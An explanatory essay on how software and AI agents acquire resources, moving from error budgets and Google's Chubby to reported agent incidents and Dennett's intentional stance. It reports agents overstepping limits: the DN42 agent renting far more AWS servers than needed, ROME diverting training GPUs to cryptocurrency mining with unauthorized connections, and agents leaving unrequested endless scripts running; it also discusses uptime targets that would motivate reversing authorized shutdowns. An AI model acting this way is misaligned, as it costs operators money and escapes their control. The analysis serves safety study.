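| 99% | 30,000 | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 300 | 4.32 minutes |
| 99.999% | 30 | 26 seconds |

A partial fault uses the budget more slowly. With a 99.9% target, a fault that affects one request in ten can last 432 minutes, or a little over seven hours.

### When the budget runs out

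Developers usually want to release new versions quickly, while the engineers responsible for reliability want fewer changes. Google uses the error budget to settle the argument. Developers may release new versions as long as some budget remains.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows how this works for a mobile game. If errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and work on the most urgent faults. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written analysis. With a budget of 3,000 errors, an outage that causes 1,500 requires an analysis but doesn't stop releases. If a bad release causes another 1,600 in the same four weeks, the total exceeds the budget and the team halts releases.

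The error budget policy is a feedback loop like a controller's, but people carry it out, and they adjust the rate of releases instead of the number of machines. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so halting releases should usually help a service meet its uptime target.

How long a halt lasts depends on the measuring period. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, note that if a team measures by calendar month, exceeding the budget on the first day halts releases for the whole month, while exceeding it on day 28 may have no effect. They prefer a rolling period, in which old errors drop out of the count one day at a time. They also warn that changes pile up during a halt. After freezes for events such as Black Friday, they expect a week with unusually many failures as the delayed versions go out.

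The method works less well when a service far exceeds its error budget. In *What SRE Could Be* (Murphy, 2022), Niall Murphy, one of the book's editors, recalls seeing a service use up its budget for the next twenty years. With a 99.99% uptime target, a complete outage of about 17.5 hours would do that. He writes that nobody understands well how a team should respond to this.

If a team has error budget left over, it has no reason to make its service more reliable. Developers can release more often, and Google suggests that engineers spend their time on services that need it more. A team with plenty of budget can also slow its own pages deliberately to learn how much delay customers will accept.

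### Raising the alarm in time

Engineers need to know before the error budget is gone that a service is using it too fast. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* uses a burn rate to measure how fast the budget is being used. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. For a 99.9% objective over 30 days, that means a constant error rate of 0.1%.

Google recommends alerting an engineer if a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget within an hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so:

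burn rate = 0.02 × 720 = 14.4

error rate = 14.4 × 0.1% = 1.44%

The alert goes off when more than 1.44% of the past hour's requests have failed. At that rate the budget would last 50 hours, which leaves time for a repair. If a healthy service suddenly fails completely, the failure rate over the past hour passes 1.44% after about 52 seconds.

People can't respond fast enough to meet the highest uptime targets. At 99.999%, a complete outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, warns that if a person has to trigger a failover, the service has probably already exceeded its budget, and recommends automating failover. Murphy says the highest target that leaves time for a human response is about 99.95%. A stricter target therefore encourages companies to let software restore a service before anyone can check whether the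 stop was deliberate.

### Chubby, the service that was too reliable

Chubby is Google's lock service, which programs spread over many machines use to agree on basic facts, such as which of several identical servers is in charge. The server that obtains the lock takes charge, and the others can see that the lock is taken. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, explains that each installation usually has five replicas and works as long as at least three are running. If the leading replica fails, the others typically elect a new leader within a few seconds.

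Burrows counted 61 outages in a sample covering 700 days of operation across several installations. 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to affect most programs much. Burrows excluded maintenance that shut down a whole data center. One installation, called global Chubby, had replicas in distant data centers and was almost always up.

Google's developers came to treat Chubby as if it never failed. One team's system, which ran on hundreds of machines, started a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby elected a new leader. By 2006, Google was reviewing how teams planned to use Chubby and was supplying software to shield their programs from its outages.

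Teams still added dependencies on global Chubby, and when it did fail, their services failed too, often visibly to users. Google therefore introduced planned outages. Engineers take global Chubby down in any quarter when real failures have not already brought its availability below target. This exposes unsafe dependencies soon after a team adds them. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the company has promised.

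A 99.99% target, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of outage in a 90-day quarter. If Chubby had been down for a total of only three minutes as the quarter neared its end, engineers could take it down for about ten more.

Like Netflix's test of its bookmarks service, planned outages make a service easier to shut down permanently, but they don't reduce the resources it uses. Global Chubby needs the same replicas after a planned outage as before.

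### Whether to add a region

Google describes its availability targets as both a minimum and a maximum. For example, suppose an online shop runs in one cloud region for $10,000 a month and is down 0.05% of the time, or 21.6 minutes in an average 30 days. A second region would cost another $10,000 a month and could take over if the first failed.

If failures in the two regions were independent, both would be down together for less than a second a month. Google warns that failures are almost never independent, because copies share software and control systems. Suppose that a fifth of the shop's downtime comes from shared causes, which stop every region at once, and the rest occurs independently in each region.

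| Regions | Monthly cost | Average downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 21 minutes 36 seconds |
| 2 | $20,000 | 4 minutes 19.6 seconds |
| 3 | $30,000 | 4 minutes 19.2 seconds |

If the shop's rule is "maximize uptime", it should add the second region and then the third, which costs $10,000 a month and saves 0.4 seconds of downtime. A fourth would save less than a thousandth of a second, but the shop should still add it under this rule. The purchases end only when they reach a limit outside the rule, such as a spending limit or an autoscaler's maximum size.

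A rule of "keep uptime at 99.9%" allows the shop 43.2 minutes of downtime a month. Its one region is down for half that time, so the shop buys nothing. If the region's downtime rose to 86.4 minutes a month, the shop would have to act. A second region would cut the downtime to about 17 minutes, and the shop would then stop buying. More careful testing might also be enough, and cost less, if bad releases caused most of the outages.

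The shop could also compare the cost with its sales. The second region keeps the shop available for an extra 0.04% of the time, so if lost sales are the only concern, the region pays for itself only if sales exceed $25 million a month. A shop that large might reasonably set a higher target.

Small changes in wording can bring the unlimited purchases back. The 21.6 minutes is an average, so the shop could still miss its target in a month with a long outage. If the rule were "make the chance of meeting 99.9% as high as possible", the shop would have reason to buy every extra region that raised the chance even slightly. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article about goals for AI systems, makes the same point with a system whose goal is that at least one car be pink. Its best plan would be to turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that made success even slightly more likely. Bostrom's paperclip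 maker keeps recounting its 32 paperclips for a similar reason.

A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success would let the system stop after one car, but Arbital notes that it also accepts the extreme plan. Likewise, a 99.9% uptime target gives the shop no reason to rent ten regions, but doesn't forbid it if the target is only a minimum. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that an agent that accepts "good enough" may even turn itself into a maximizer.

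### Below the target

An uptime target that can be met removes the reason to buy more uptime only while the service meets it. When the service falls below the target, the pressure to restore it returns. Hilton and colleagues list several alternatives to halting releases, including paying for copies in another region and running more replicas, if analysis shows that this would help. An error budget limits how much failure a team may risk but not how much money it may spend, so the team needs a separate spending limit.

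Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to hunger. Food is fairly cheap, and a good person can want it, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

A single authorized shutdown can put a service below its uptime target. If the shop's owner closes the site for eight hours, that uses 11 times the monthly error budget for a 99.9% target. Software that had to meet the target would then have a reason to reverse the shutdown, just as software that maximized uptime would. The target therefore has to exclude authorized shutdowns. Google once did this for the site where advertisers managed their campaigns, by counting regular maintenance as planned downtime that didn't affect the target.

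Some unplanned shutdowns need the same treatment. In another of Google's examples, a fault in a contacts program shows one user's private contacts to another, and Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down during the repair. If the target measures only whether the program answers requests, leaving the faulty program running would score better than taking it down.

### Changing the measurement or the number

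Whether a shutdown counts against the error budget can also depend on how success is measured. Google notes that server logs miss requests that never reach a server. If the shop calculates its success rate from those logs, a complete shutdown adds no failures. A test program that tries to load the site from outside would record a failure on every attempt during the shutdown.

A team could therefore meet its target on paper while customers saw errors. SatisfIA, a project on AI agents that do not maximize, cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure usually stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and adds that settling for "good enough" does not solve this problem. Thurgood's policy covers one case by requiring the team to work on reliability even if wrongly classified errors have hidden an overspent budget. Google also recommends checking measured failures against customers'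 complaints.

People can also change the target. Google advises loosening it if the service misses it but customers are happy, and tightening it if the service meets it but customers are unhappy. Murphy doubts that the usual numbers of nines, as in 99.9% or 99.99%, have a firm basis, so the target may have no natural value.

A target based on current performance can keep rising. Suppose the online shop sets its target at the 99.95% uptime it already achieves. A few bad months push uptime below that, so the shop adds a second region. Uptime rises to 99.99%, customers get used to it, and the shop adopts that as its next target. The shop can meet each target, but it may go on buying capacity as if it were maximizing uptime. Google advises against basing targets on current performance. Chubby's planned outages also help prevent this cycle, because they stop users from expecting more uptime than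 the target.

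## AI agents that provision computing resources

In the cases described so far, people decided in advance how software could add machines. They chose an autoscaler's target and maximum size, or they wrote the program that sent requests to Cloud Run. An AI agent with cloud credentials can make these decisions itself, because it can estimate how many servers a task needs and then write and run the commands to rent them within minutes.

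### Five large servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network where hobbyists practice running internet infrastructure by linking their computers over private connections and exchanging routing information, as internet providers do. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes what happened after an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request to the network's registry on May 9, 2026. The writer introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join and index DN42. The agent asked an administrator to register it because its instructions did not let it write code in Git repositories. It had about a week before its AWS key expired.

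Members told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. Some worried that an index would require a port scan, in which a program contacts many addresses to see which services respond. Such scans are fairly common on DN42, according to Lan Tian's post, but members usually announce them first, let others opt out and keep the request rate reasonable.

The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ, the agent chose five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, and added load balancers and Lambda functions. The agent's stated plan was to scan at 20 gigabits per second "with redundancy and fail-over capacity". DN42 members estimated that one server costing $5 a month could have handled the scan.

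The plan was excessive even by its own standard, because any one of the five servers could have supplied the 20 gigabits per second. Redundancy was also of little use, because the owner of an interrupted scan can restart it from the last address, and no customers are waiting. More speed could not have made a complete scan possible. DN42's newer addresses come from a range of 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. At 20 gigabits per second, with 100-byte probes, a scan would cover 25 million addresses a second and take about 1.7 × 10²¹ years. A practical scan has to start from a list of addresses that members use.

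The agent then multiplied the servers by repeatedly applying a template that described them. The template was for CloudFormation, an AWS tool that creates a set of resources from one file. If a user applies a template to an existing set, CloudFormation adjusts that set, but if the user creates a new set from the same template, it makes a second copy. The agent evidently did the latter. A command to create five servers adds five more every time it runs, whereas a controller with a desired state of five does nothing once five are running. The reason for the repeated runs is unknown, but an earlier attempt may have seemed to fail, or the agent may have lost track of it.

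The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. A budget alarm might not have helped, because AWS's billing is delayed. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Servers of this size usually cost about $2 an hour, so the original five would have cost about $240 for the day. Most of the bill must have come from the copies, the load balancers and the data traffic. The operator blamed the repeated deployments. DN42 members may have added to the cost, because Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and on trying "tarpits", traps that keep an automated visitor busy.

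The evidence for this account is thin. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that it depends on Lan Tian's post and the operator's own statements, because the original request and email cannot be publicly checked. One DN42 member suspected a scam on the first day. The $6,531.30 figure comes from an email the operator sent to the mailing list about an hour after announcing that they had stopped the agent. The same email asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

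If the account is accurate, this was a clear case of unintended resource acquisition. The operator wanted an index of the network and had not decided to rent several copies of a large server group. The agent told DN42's members that it needed explicit permission to write code in a Git repository, which was free, but apparently nothing required it to ask before renting the servers.

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive server types in any account that an agent can use. This would have made each copy much cheaper but would not have prevented the duplication. The operator said they needed a better agent next time. DN42's members banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people could take part.

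### Four attempts to start a loop

The DN42 agent spent a lot of money in a day, whereas the agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used very few resources at a time but kept going. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock. The agents talked with people and one another on the chat service Discord.

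The researchers became interested in loops because of a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. It turned out that a person had stepped in every few messages and made them write more. Flux, or a new agent with the same name, was running again for the later tests.

The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. Someone who did not own the agents made four attempts, each more ambitious than the one before:

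1. The researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recently changed file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped.
2. The researcher asked Ash to record the time of each check in a file and to watch the same file for signs that it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had any condition for ending.
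3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. It sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

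In the first attempt, Ash used a form of backoff and, unlike the kubelet, eventually stopped trying. In the second, Ash provided permanent monitoring that the researcher had not requested. When the researcher asked what would happen if they made the same request for ten files, Ash listed "Resource waste" among the problems and warned that the scripts would be hard to kill later. It left the two existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

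The fourth attempt is less surprising, because both agents were following an instruction to reply to every message. But they also added things that nobody had requested. They designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and Flux scheduled a recurring job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. That job could keep running after the conversation ended.

Even at $10 per million tokens, the 60,000 tokens in this nine-day exchange would cost only 60 cents. A loop this cheap would not set off a billing alarm, so it could last as long as an orphaned disk.

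In another test, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember every conversation, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes, which disabled the email server. The agents had not told their owner that they were using up storage for someone else.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. The software that ran the agents, OpenClaw, let them schedule tasks and wake up every 30 minutes to continue a plan, but they rarely used these features to pursue a goal on their own initiative. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Bugs in the scheduling explain part of this, but the pattern continued after an update. The endless scripts therefore look more like careless answers to particular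 requests than attempts by the agents to keep themselves running.

### Stopping an agent and stopping what it started

Ash's two scripts were ordinary processes on its virtual machine. They would have kept running if the owner had ended only the conversation in which Ash created them, but shutting down the virtual machine would have stopped both the scripts and the agent. In the DN42 case, shutting down the agent's own machine would not have been enough, because the agent had rented separate servers. The operator reported stopping the agent after about 24 hours, but it is unclear whether any of the servers kept running afterward. Under AWS's ordinary terms, they would have run until someone terminated them.

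Letting the agent's AWS key expire would not have solved this either, because it would have stopped the agent from deleting its existing servers as well as from renting more. An expiry date on the servers themselves would have removed them whether or not the agent still worked.

Kubernetes can delete a Deployment's Pods because it records which object owns which. An agent that runs commands in a cloud account leaves no such record unless someone sets one up. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own account. This also makes cleanup easier, because everything in the account belongs to that agent and the operator doesn't have to work out which servers are safe to delete.

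When an agent runs on a provider's computers, closing the browser tab doesn't necessarily stop it, and users may not know what does. In *AI Agent continued running and consuming usage even after closing workspace*, a user of the programming service Replit described an agent that seemed stuck. The user refreshed the page and left the workspace, but the agent appeared to keep working and adding charges, and the user couldn't find a clear stop button.

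A proper stop button may also fail. *I Pressed Stop, Deep Research Pressed Continue* reports a charge of £187.74 from Google's research agent after the user stopped the session. A reply asked for details and said the charge looked wrong and was under investigation. A billing error could have produced the charge even if the stop worked. If the agent did continue, this was shutdown resistance only in the broad sense that includes software faults, because nothing in the exchange suggests that the agent acted to avoid being stopped.

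An agent may be unable to stop itself. During one argument in the *Agents of Chaos* tests, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept answering when people addressed it. These announcements had no effect on OpenClaw, which passed each new message to the model, and Ash had no way to mute the channel. Ash's owner could have stopped it by disconnecting it from Discord.

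### Loops in the code that runs agents

OpenClaw is one of many programs that run a language model in a loop. A typical one sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a web search. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop usually ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. If nothing else can end the loop, the model's output determines how long it runs.

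Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for loops that could continue without a limit. They collected 6,549 publicly available agent projects written in the Python language, with 33 million lines of code, and built a program called IAL-Scan to examine them. It works in four stages:

1. It reads the code and maps which steps can lead to which others, including links that a software framework creates behind the scenes.
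2. It finds cycles in this map, meaning paths that lead back to their own starting point.
3. It keeps the cycles that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or that make a stored record grow.
4. It checks whether an effective limit covers each remaining cycle.

This produced 340 candidates. A language model discarded all but 74, which two of the researchers examined. They confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the collection. The other six were false alarms.

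An effective limit might be a maximum number of turns or retries, a time limit or a spending budget. It has to cover the whole cycle and apply whatever the model writes. In one confirmed case, in the Bisheng project, the loop continues as long as the model requests another web search. The researchers did not count the loop's exit as a limit because the model's output controls it. In another, in an assistant published by the chip company Nvidia, the program responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, so repeated empty answers would keep the loop going.

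A limit can also fail because it applies to each attempt rather than to the whole task. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most 10 turns and a second agent checks it. If the second can send the report back any number of times, the first gets another 10 turns each time. An Erlang program's restart limit fails in the same way when Kubernetes keeps restarting the whole program.

The confirmed loops fall into these groups:

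| What repeats | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Tool calls, for as long as the model requests them | 16 |
| Conversations among agents | 14 |
| Workflows that return to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the same process | 7 |
| Other repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

Kubernetes's endless restarts of a small program cost almost nothing, but an agent's retry may pay for another model call. Calls can also get more expensive as a loop continues. If each round adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation and the model rereads all of it, then after *n* rounds it has read:

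1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 500 × *n* × (*n* + 1) tokens

If an agent stuck in a loop adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation each round and resends the whole record to the model, it will have sent 5.05 million tokens after 100 rounds, although the conversation contains only 100,000. Hou and colleagues found growing records of this kind in 19 of the 68 loops. Such a loop may eventually end with an error when the record exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once.

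### What reading the code can miss

IAL-Scan uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. The researchers confirmed by reading the code that an agent could repeat indefinitely in each of the 68 loops, but they did not measure how often this happens in practice. A model that nearly always gives a usable answer might go through the Nvidia loop thousands of times without trouble.

The program also misses some loops. The researchers checked 239 other places that two simpler AI-based methods had flagged, and found seven more loops without an effective limit. The total number of missed loops is unknown, because all three methods may have overlooked some. The discarding stage also gave inconsistent results, with the language model keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

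IAL-Scan's six false alarms all involved loops whose limits were hard to recognize because they were in indirect or unusual places, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework's default setting. The tool supports only Python and eight frameworks, and it has trouble with custom stopping rules. It also doesn't cover cases where the code looks sound but the agent makes no progress.

An agent can also create a loop that was not in its code. Ash wrote its two endless scripts at runtime, so scanning OpenClaw beforehand could not have found them. A chat message started the nine-day exchange. At DN42, the problem was a command that finished successfully each time, and an analyst reading the agent's code might have found nothing wrong.

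Limits on turns have a related weakness, because they cap the number of steps but not the cost of each step. An agent limited to 50 turns that rents five servers per turn would end with 250 servers, which would keep running after its loop stopped.

A budget limits spending only if something enforces it. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job using Claude that failed and exceeded its budget by 860%, which implies a budget of about $190,000. The overspending may have come from poor planning rather than a loop, but an enforced limit at the budgeted amount would have prevented most of it either way.

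### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes an unusual case that occurred during the model's training. ROME is an open-source language model that carries out programming tasks by running commands. Part of its training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in high-scoring attempts.

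Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform many calculations to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

The engineers compared the times of the firewall alerts with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was running code. They also found from the logs that the agent itself had started the commands responsible. It had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining and made unauthorized network connections. It had not been instructed to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

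The diversion added to the team's costs and slowed the work it had assigned to the GPUs, though the account gives no figures for either. The first warning came from the firewall, not from measurements of training progress. If the agent had used the GPUs for something that produced no unusual network traffic, the team might have taken longer to notice.

The team called these actions "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools during reinforcement learning. The word "instrumental" recalls Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about gathering resources. But the incident is weak evidence for their argument, because mining would help the agent write programs that pass their tests only if it could collect the coins and spend them on something useful for that task. The report does not describe the agent using any coins.

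The model may instead have reproduced patterns from its training data, which included a great deal of public code and possibly mining software. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a useless action that happens to occur in a successful attempt. If an agent starts a mining program and then solves its task, and training rewards the whole attempt, the agent becomes more likely to do both again. The published account doesn't establish which of these happened, or whether the agent had some purpose for the coins.

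In response, the team sorted the unsafe behavior into categories and built new training examples to discourage it, including tasks that tested whether an agent would stay within its permissions. This was sensible because the agent had learned the behavior, but retraining is harder to verify than a limit on retries, which an engineer can read in the code. The team could only observe whether the agent misbehaved less often.

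### Where the acquisition came from

The cause matters because it determines what the operator has to fix.

| Case | Main source | Most direct repair |
|---|---|---|
| DN42 servers | A repeated command | Update the existing set of servers instead of creating another |
| Ash's background scripts | A missing limit | Give every script an end time |
| Nine-day conversation | A missing limit | Set a maximum number of messages |
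| Loops in agent code | A missing limit | Apply a limit to the whole cycle |
| ROME's mining | Learned behavior | Change the training and restrict what the agent can run |

The sources overlap. Repeating the template multiplied the DN42 agent's servers, but it does not explain why the agent initially chose five large ones. "Redundancy" and "fail-over capacity" are standard recommendations for services that customers depend on, and a model trained on cloud engineers' writing might apply them to a hobbyist's scan. If so, the agent had learned sound advice about reliability but not when to apply it. Ash's scripts may likewise reflect server administration practice, where programs that monitor files are often meant to run indefinitely.

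Unlike ROME, these two agents provided too much of something their tasks needed. A scan needs at least one computer, and monitoring a file needs some kind of repeated check. An operator could have corrected both agents with a clearer instruction, such as "use one small server". Cryptocurrency was of no use in ROME's tasks, and few people would think to forbid mining when they ask an agent to repair a program.

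A limit on the number of machines would have helped at DN42, whatever the agent's reason for renting them. It would not have prevented ROME's mining, because ROME used GPUs that the team had already provided. To detect the diversion, the team had to check what the machines were doing.

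## What the cases share and where they differ

An AI agent that rents servers and a controller that replaces Pods can both leave a company with machines it doesn't want. The table compares these two with the other main cases. The operator is the person or team a system runs for, and a system represents its operator if it stores any information about who they are or what they want. A stored number such as "three replicas" doesn't count, because it doesn't record who chose it or why.

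| Case | Held constant | If a part disappears | Stop that works | Limit on growth | Represents its operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang supervisor | Listed processes | Restarts it | Shutting down the supervisor | The programmer's list | No |
| Kubernetes Deployment | Number of Pods | Creates another | Deleting the Deployment | The stored number | No |
| Argo CD with self-heal | Match with Git | Restores it | Changing Git first | The files in Git | No |
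| Puppet at Reddit | Stored configuration | Restarts it | Changing that configuration | Does not grow | No |
| Kubernetes autoscaler | Load per Pod | Another controller replaces it | Setting the count to zero | The owner's maximum | No |
| Slack's autoscaler | Processor use and busy threads | Other automation replaces it | A manual switch | The owner's maximum | No |
| DynamoDB's Enactors | Match with the latest plan | The other two continue | Disabling all three | Does not grow | No |
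| Global Chubby | Availability near its target | The rest elect a leader | A planned outage | Fixed number of replicas | No |
| Milkie Way's program | Nothing | Cloud Run can start another | Shutting down the services | Google's default maximum | No |
| Abandoned test disk | Nothing | It stays deleted | Deleting it | Does not grow | No |
| Ash's scripts | An up-to-date file | Unknown | Shutting down the machine | None set | No |
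| DN42 agent | Nothing | Unknown | Stopping agent and servers separately | None reported | Yes |

### Where a stop takes effect

To stop something managed by a Deployment, Argo CD or Puppet, an operator has to change the stored desired state. If someone stops it directly, without changing that record, the controller reverses the stop. Kubernetes' delete command for ReplicationControllers relies on the controller following the record. A ReplicationController is an older kind of record that also sets how many Pods to keep running. According to Kubernetes, the command first sets that number to zero, waits for the controller that would otherwise replace the Pods to remove them all, and then deletes the record.

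An orderly stop therefore depends on a working controller. If the controller has crashed, the Pods will keep running even though the record now specifies none.

Whether an action is "below" a controller depends on which controller is meant, because the record one controller works from can itself be created by another. An engineer who deletes a ReplicaSet is acting above the loop that maintains its Pods but below the loop that restores the ReplicaSet.

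Stopping a controller is also different from stopping what it manages, as when AWS disabled DynamoDB's Enactors but kept the database running.

### What growth follows

The autoscalers add capacity in response to a measurement, and people set both the speed and the limit. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, a proposal to make the speed adjustable, gives an example setting for services that need to respond quickly to traffic. It allows up to a tenfold increase each minute, so if the measured load is high enough, a service can go from one Pod to 10, 100 and then 1,000, as long as it stays within the maximum.

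However, someone other than the owner may have set the limit, as Google did for Milkie Way's program. The DN42 agent fits the pattern less well, because its servers multiplied through repeated commands that no measurement had triggered, and the operator had to end the growth.

### How controllers combine

Kubernetes uses many simple controllers instead of one large program, so that the failure of one does less damage. Each can act on the state that others report. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a house where one controller runs the heating and another turns on a frost-protection heater if a room gets very cold. If the owner switches off the heating before a winter holiday, it stays off, but the second heater comes on once the room is cold enough. The owner may want exactly that, but it would surprise someone who thought they had turned off all the heat.

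The same thing can happen to a stopped service. An engineer sets a Deployment's replica count to zero, so the Deployment controller removes the Pods and the autoscaler stops adjusting the count. The stop works at first, but the file that describes the service still lists three replicas. When a colleague applies that file a week later to change an unrelated setting, the count returns to three, the Deployment controller starts three Pods, and the autoscaler can again raise the count up to its maximum.

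The Kubernetes documentation recommends leaving the replica count out of a service's configuration file when the service has an autoscaler, because the file and the autoscaler can otherwise keep overriding each other. Removing the count requires care, because it can drop to the default of one, and that default would start a Pod for a service that was at zero.

If Reddit's engineers had tested their autoscaler alone, it would have stayed off. They would have discovered the problem only by testing it together with Puppet.

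### What persists without a controller

An abandoned disk stays only because nobody deletes it. Engineers can deliberately create similar leftovers in Kubernetes. *Deleting a ReplicaSet* demonstrates a command option that deletes the ReplicaSet but leaves its Pods running. If one of those Pods is then deleted, no controller replaces it until a new ReplicaSet with the same selector takes over the remaining Pods.

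A Pod's resistance to deletion comes from the records and controllers around it, so a Pod can become easy to remove permanently, and then hard again, without any change to the program inside it.

### Who the software works for

None of the controllers in the table has a model of its operator. In Kubernetes, even the "owner" of a Pod is another record, not a person. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it can foresee someone turning it off. A ReplicaSet controller has no information about anyone who might want to turn it off, so replacing a deleted Pod can't be part of a plan to stop that person.

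The DN42 agent did have such information. Its first message, quoted in *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, named its user and the user's deadline, yet the agent still rented far too much capacity. An agent can know who its operator is and what they asked for without knowing how much they would be willing to pay.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Software can have goals without representing its operator, so the question of whether these controllers are goal-directed remains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to answer questions of this kind by asking how best to predict a thing's behavior. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three methods:

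- From the *physical stance*, we use the thing's material makeup and the laws of physics.
- From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour on its dial.
- From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

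Dennett holds that something really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior in many situations. To keep this from including everything, he excludes cases where talk of desires adds no predictive power. For example, we could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it wants to stay where it is, but we already knew that it would stay put.

Dennett includes thermostats, but only as the most minimal case. We can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "beliefs" have little to do with heat. As a system gets more ways to sense and affect its surroundings, it becomes harder to give the system a different job without it detecting the change. Dennett sees no "magic moment" on the way from thermostats to people.

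An autoscaler is close to the thermostat's end of this scale. It applies the same formula to compare a measurement with a target, whether the measurement is processor use, memory or a figure that the customer supplies. As long as extra servers reduce the load, the intentional stance predicts the autoscaler's behavior well. We can say that it wants each server at 60% load, believes that more servers will achieve this, and will therefore add some when the load reaches 90%.

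Treating the autoscaler as a rational agent gives the wrong prediction if extra replicas stop helping. A rational agent would notice after several additions that the load was still at 90% and would try something else. The design stance correctly predicts that the autoscaler will keep adding replicas up to its maximum. We could keep the intentional account by attributing to the autoscaler a fixed belief that more replicas always help, but we would be choosing that belief to fit behavior we already knew from the formula, much as with the lectern.

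Dennett's essay contains a good objection to this verdict. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real, because the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. So being able to predict a system in another way doesn't show that it lacks beliefs and desires. Dennett also doesn't require perfect rationality, and people, too, repeat actions that don't work.

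The objection shows that an occasional failure isn't enough to rule out goals. But the Martians' method misses the pattern in the broker's behavior, while the autoscaler's formula describes all of the autoscaler's behavior in one line, including the cases where the intentional stance predicts wrongly. Describing an autoscaler in terms of wants and beliefs is convenient shorthand, but it adds nothing to the formula.

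Another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objects to treating thermostats this way at all. An animal looks for food in many ways, depending on what it senses. A purely physiological account is unlikely to reveal what these actions have in common, so describing them as food-seeking tells us something new. Bennett calls this requirement the "unity condition".

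A ReplicaSet controller does not meet this criterion, because it responds to every missing Pod by creating another. A whole cluster comes closer, because it keeps the service running through different mechanisms: the kubelet restarts containers, the ReplicaSet controller replaces Pods, and Argo CD restores deleted records. However, engineers chose these mechanisms for that purpose, so the common goal may be theirs rather than the cluster's.

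### A test based on changed consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that a system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, when its actions affected the world differently. The system must have some way to learn about the change. This test doesn't depend on which description of the system is most convenient. A company that sets prices to maximize profit would set them differently if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

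Their worked example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips into the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is:

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

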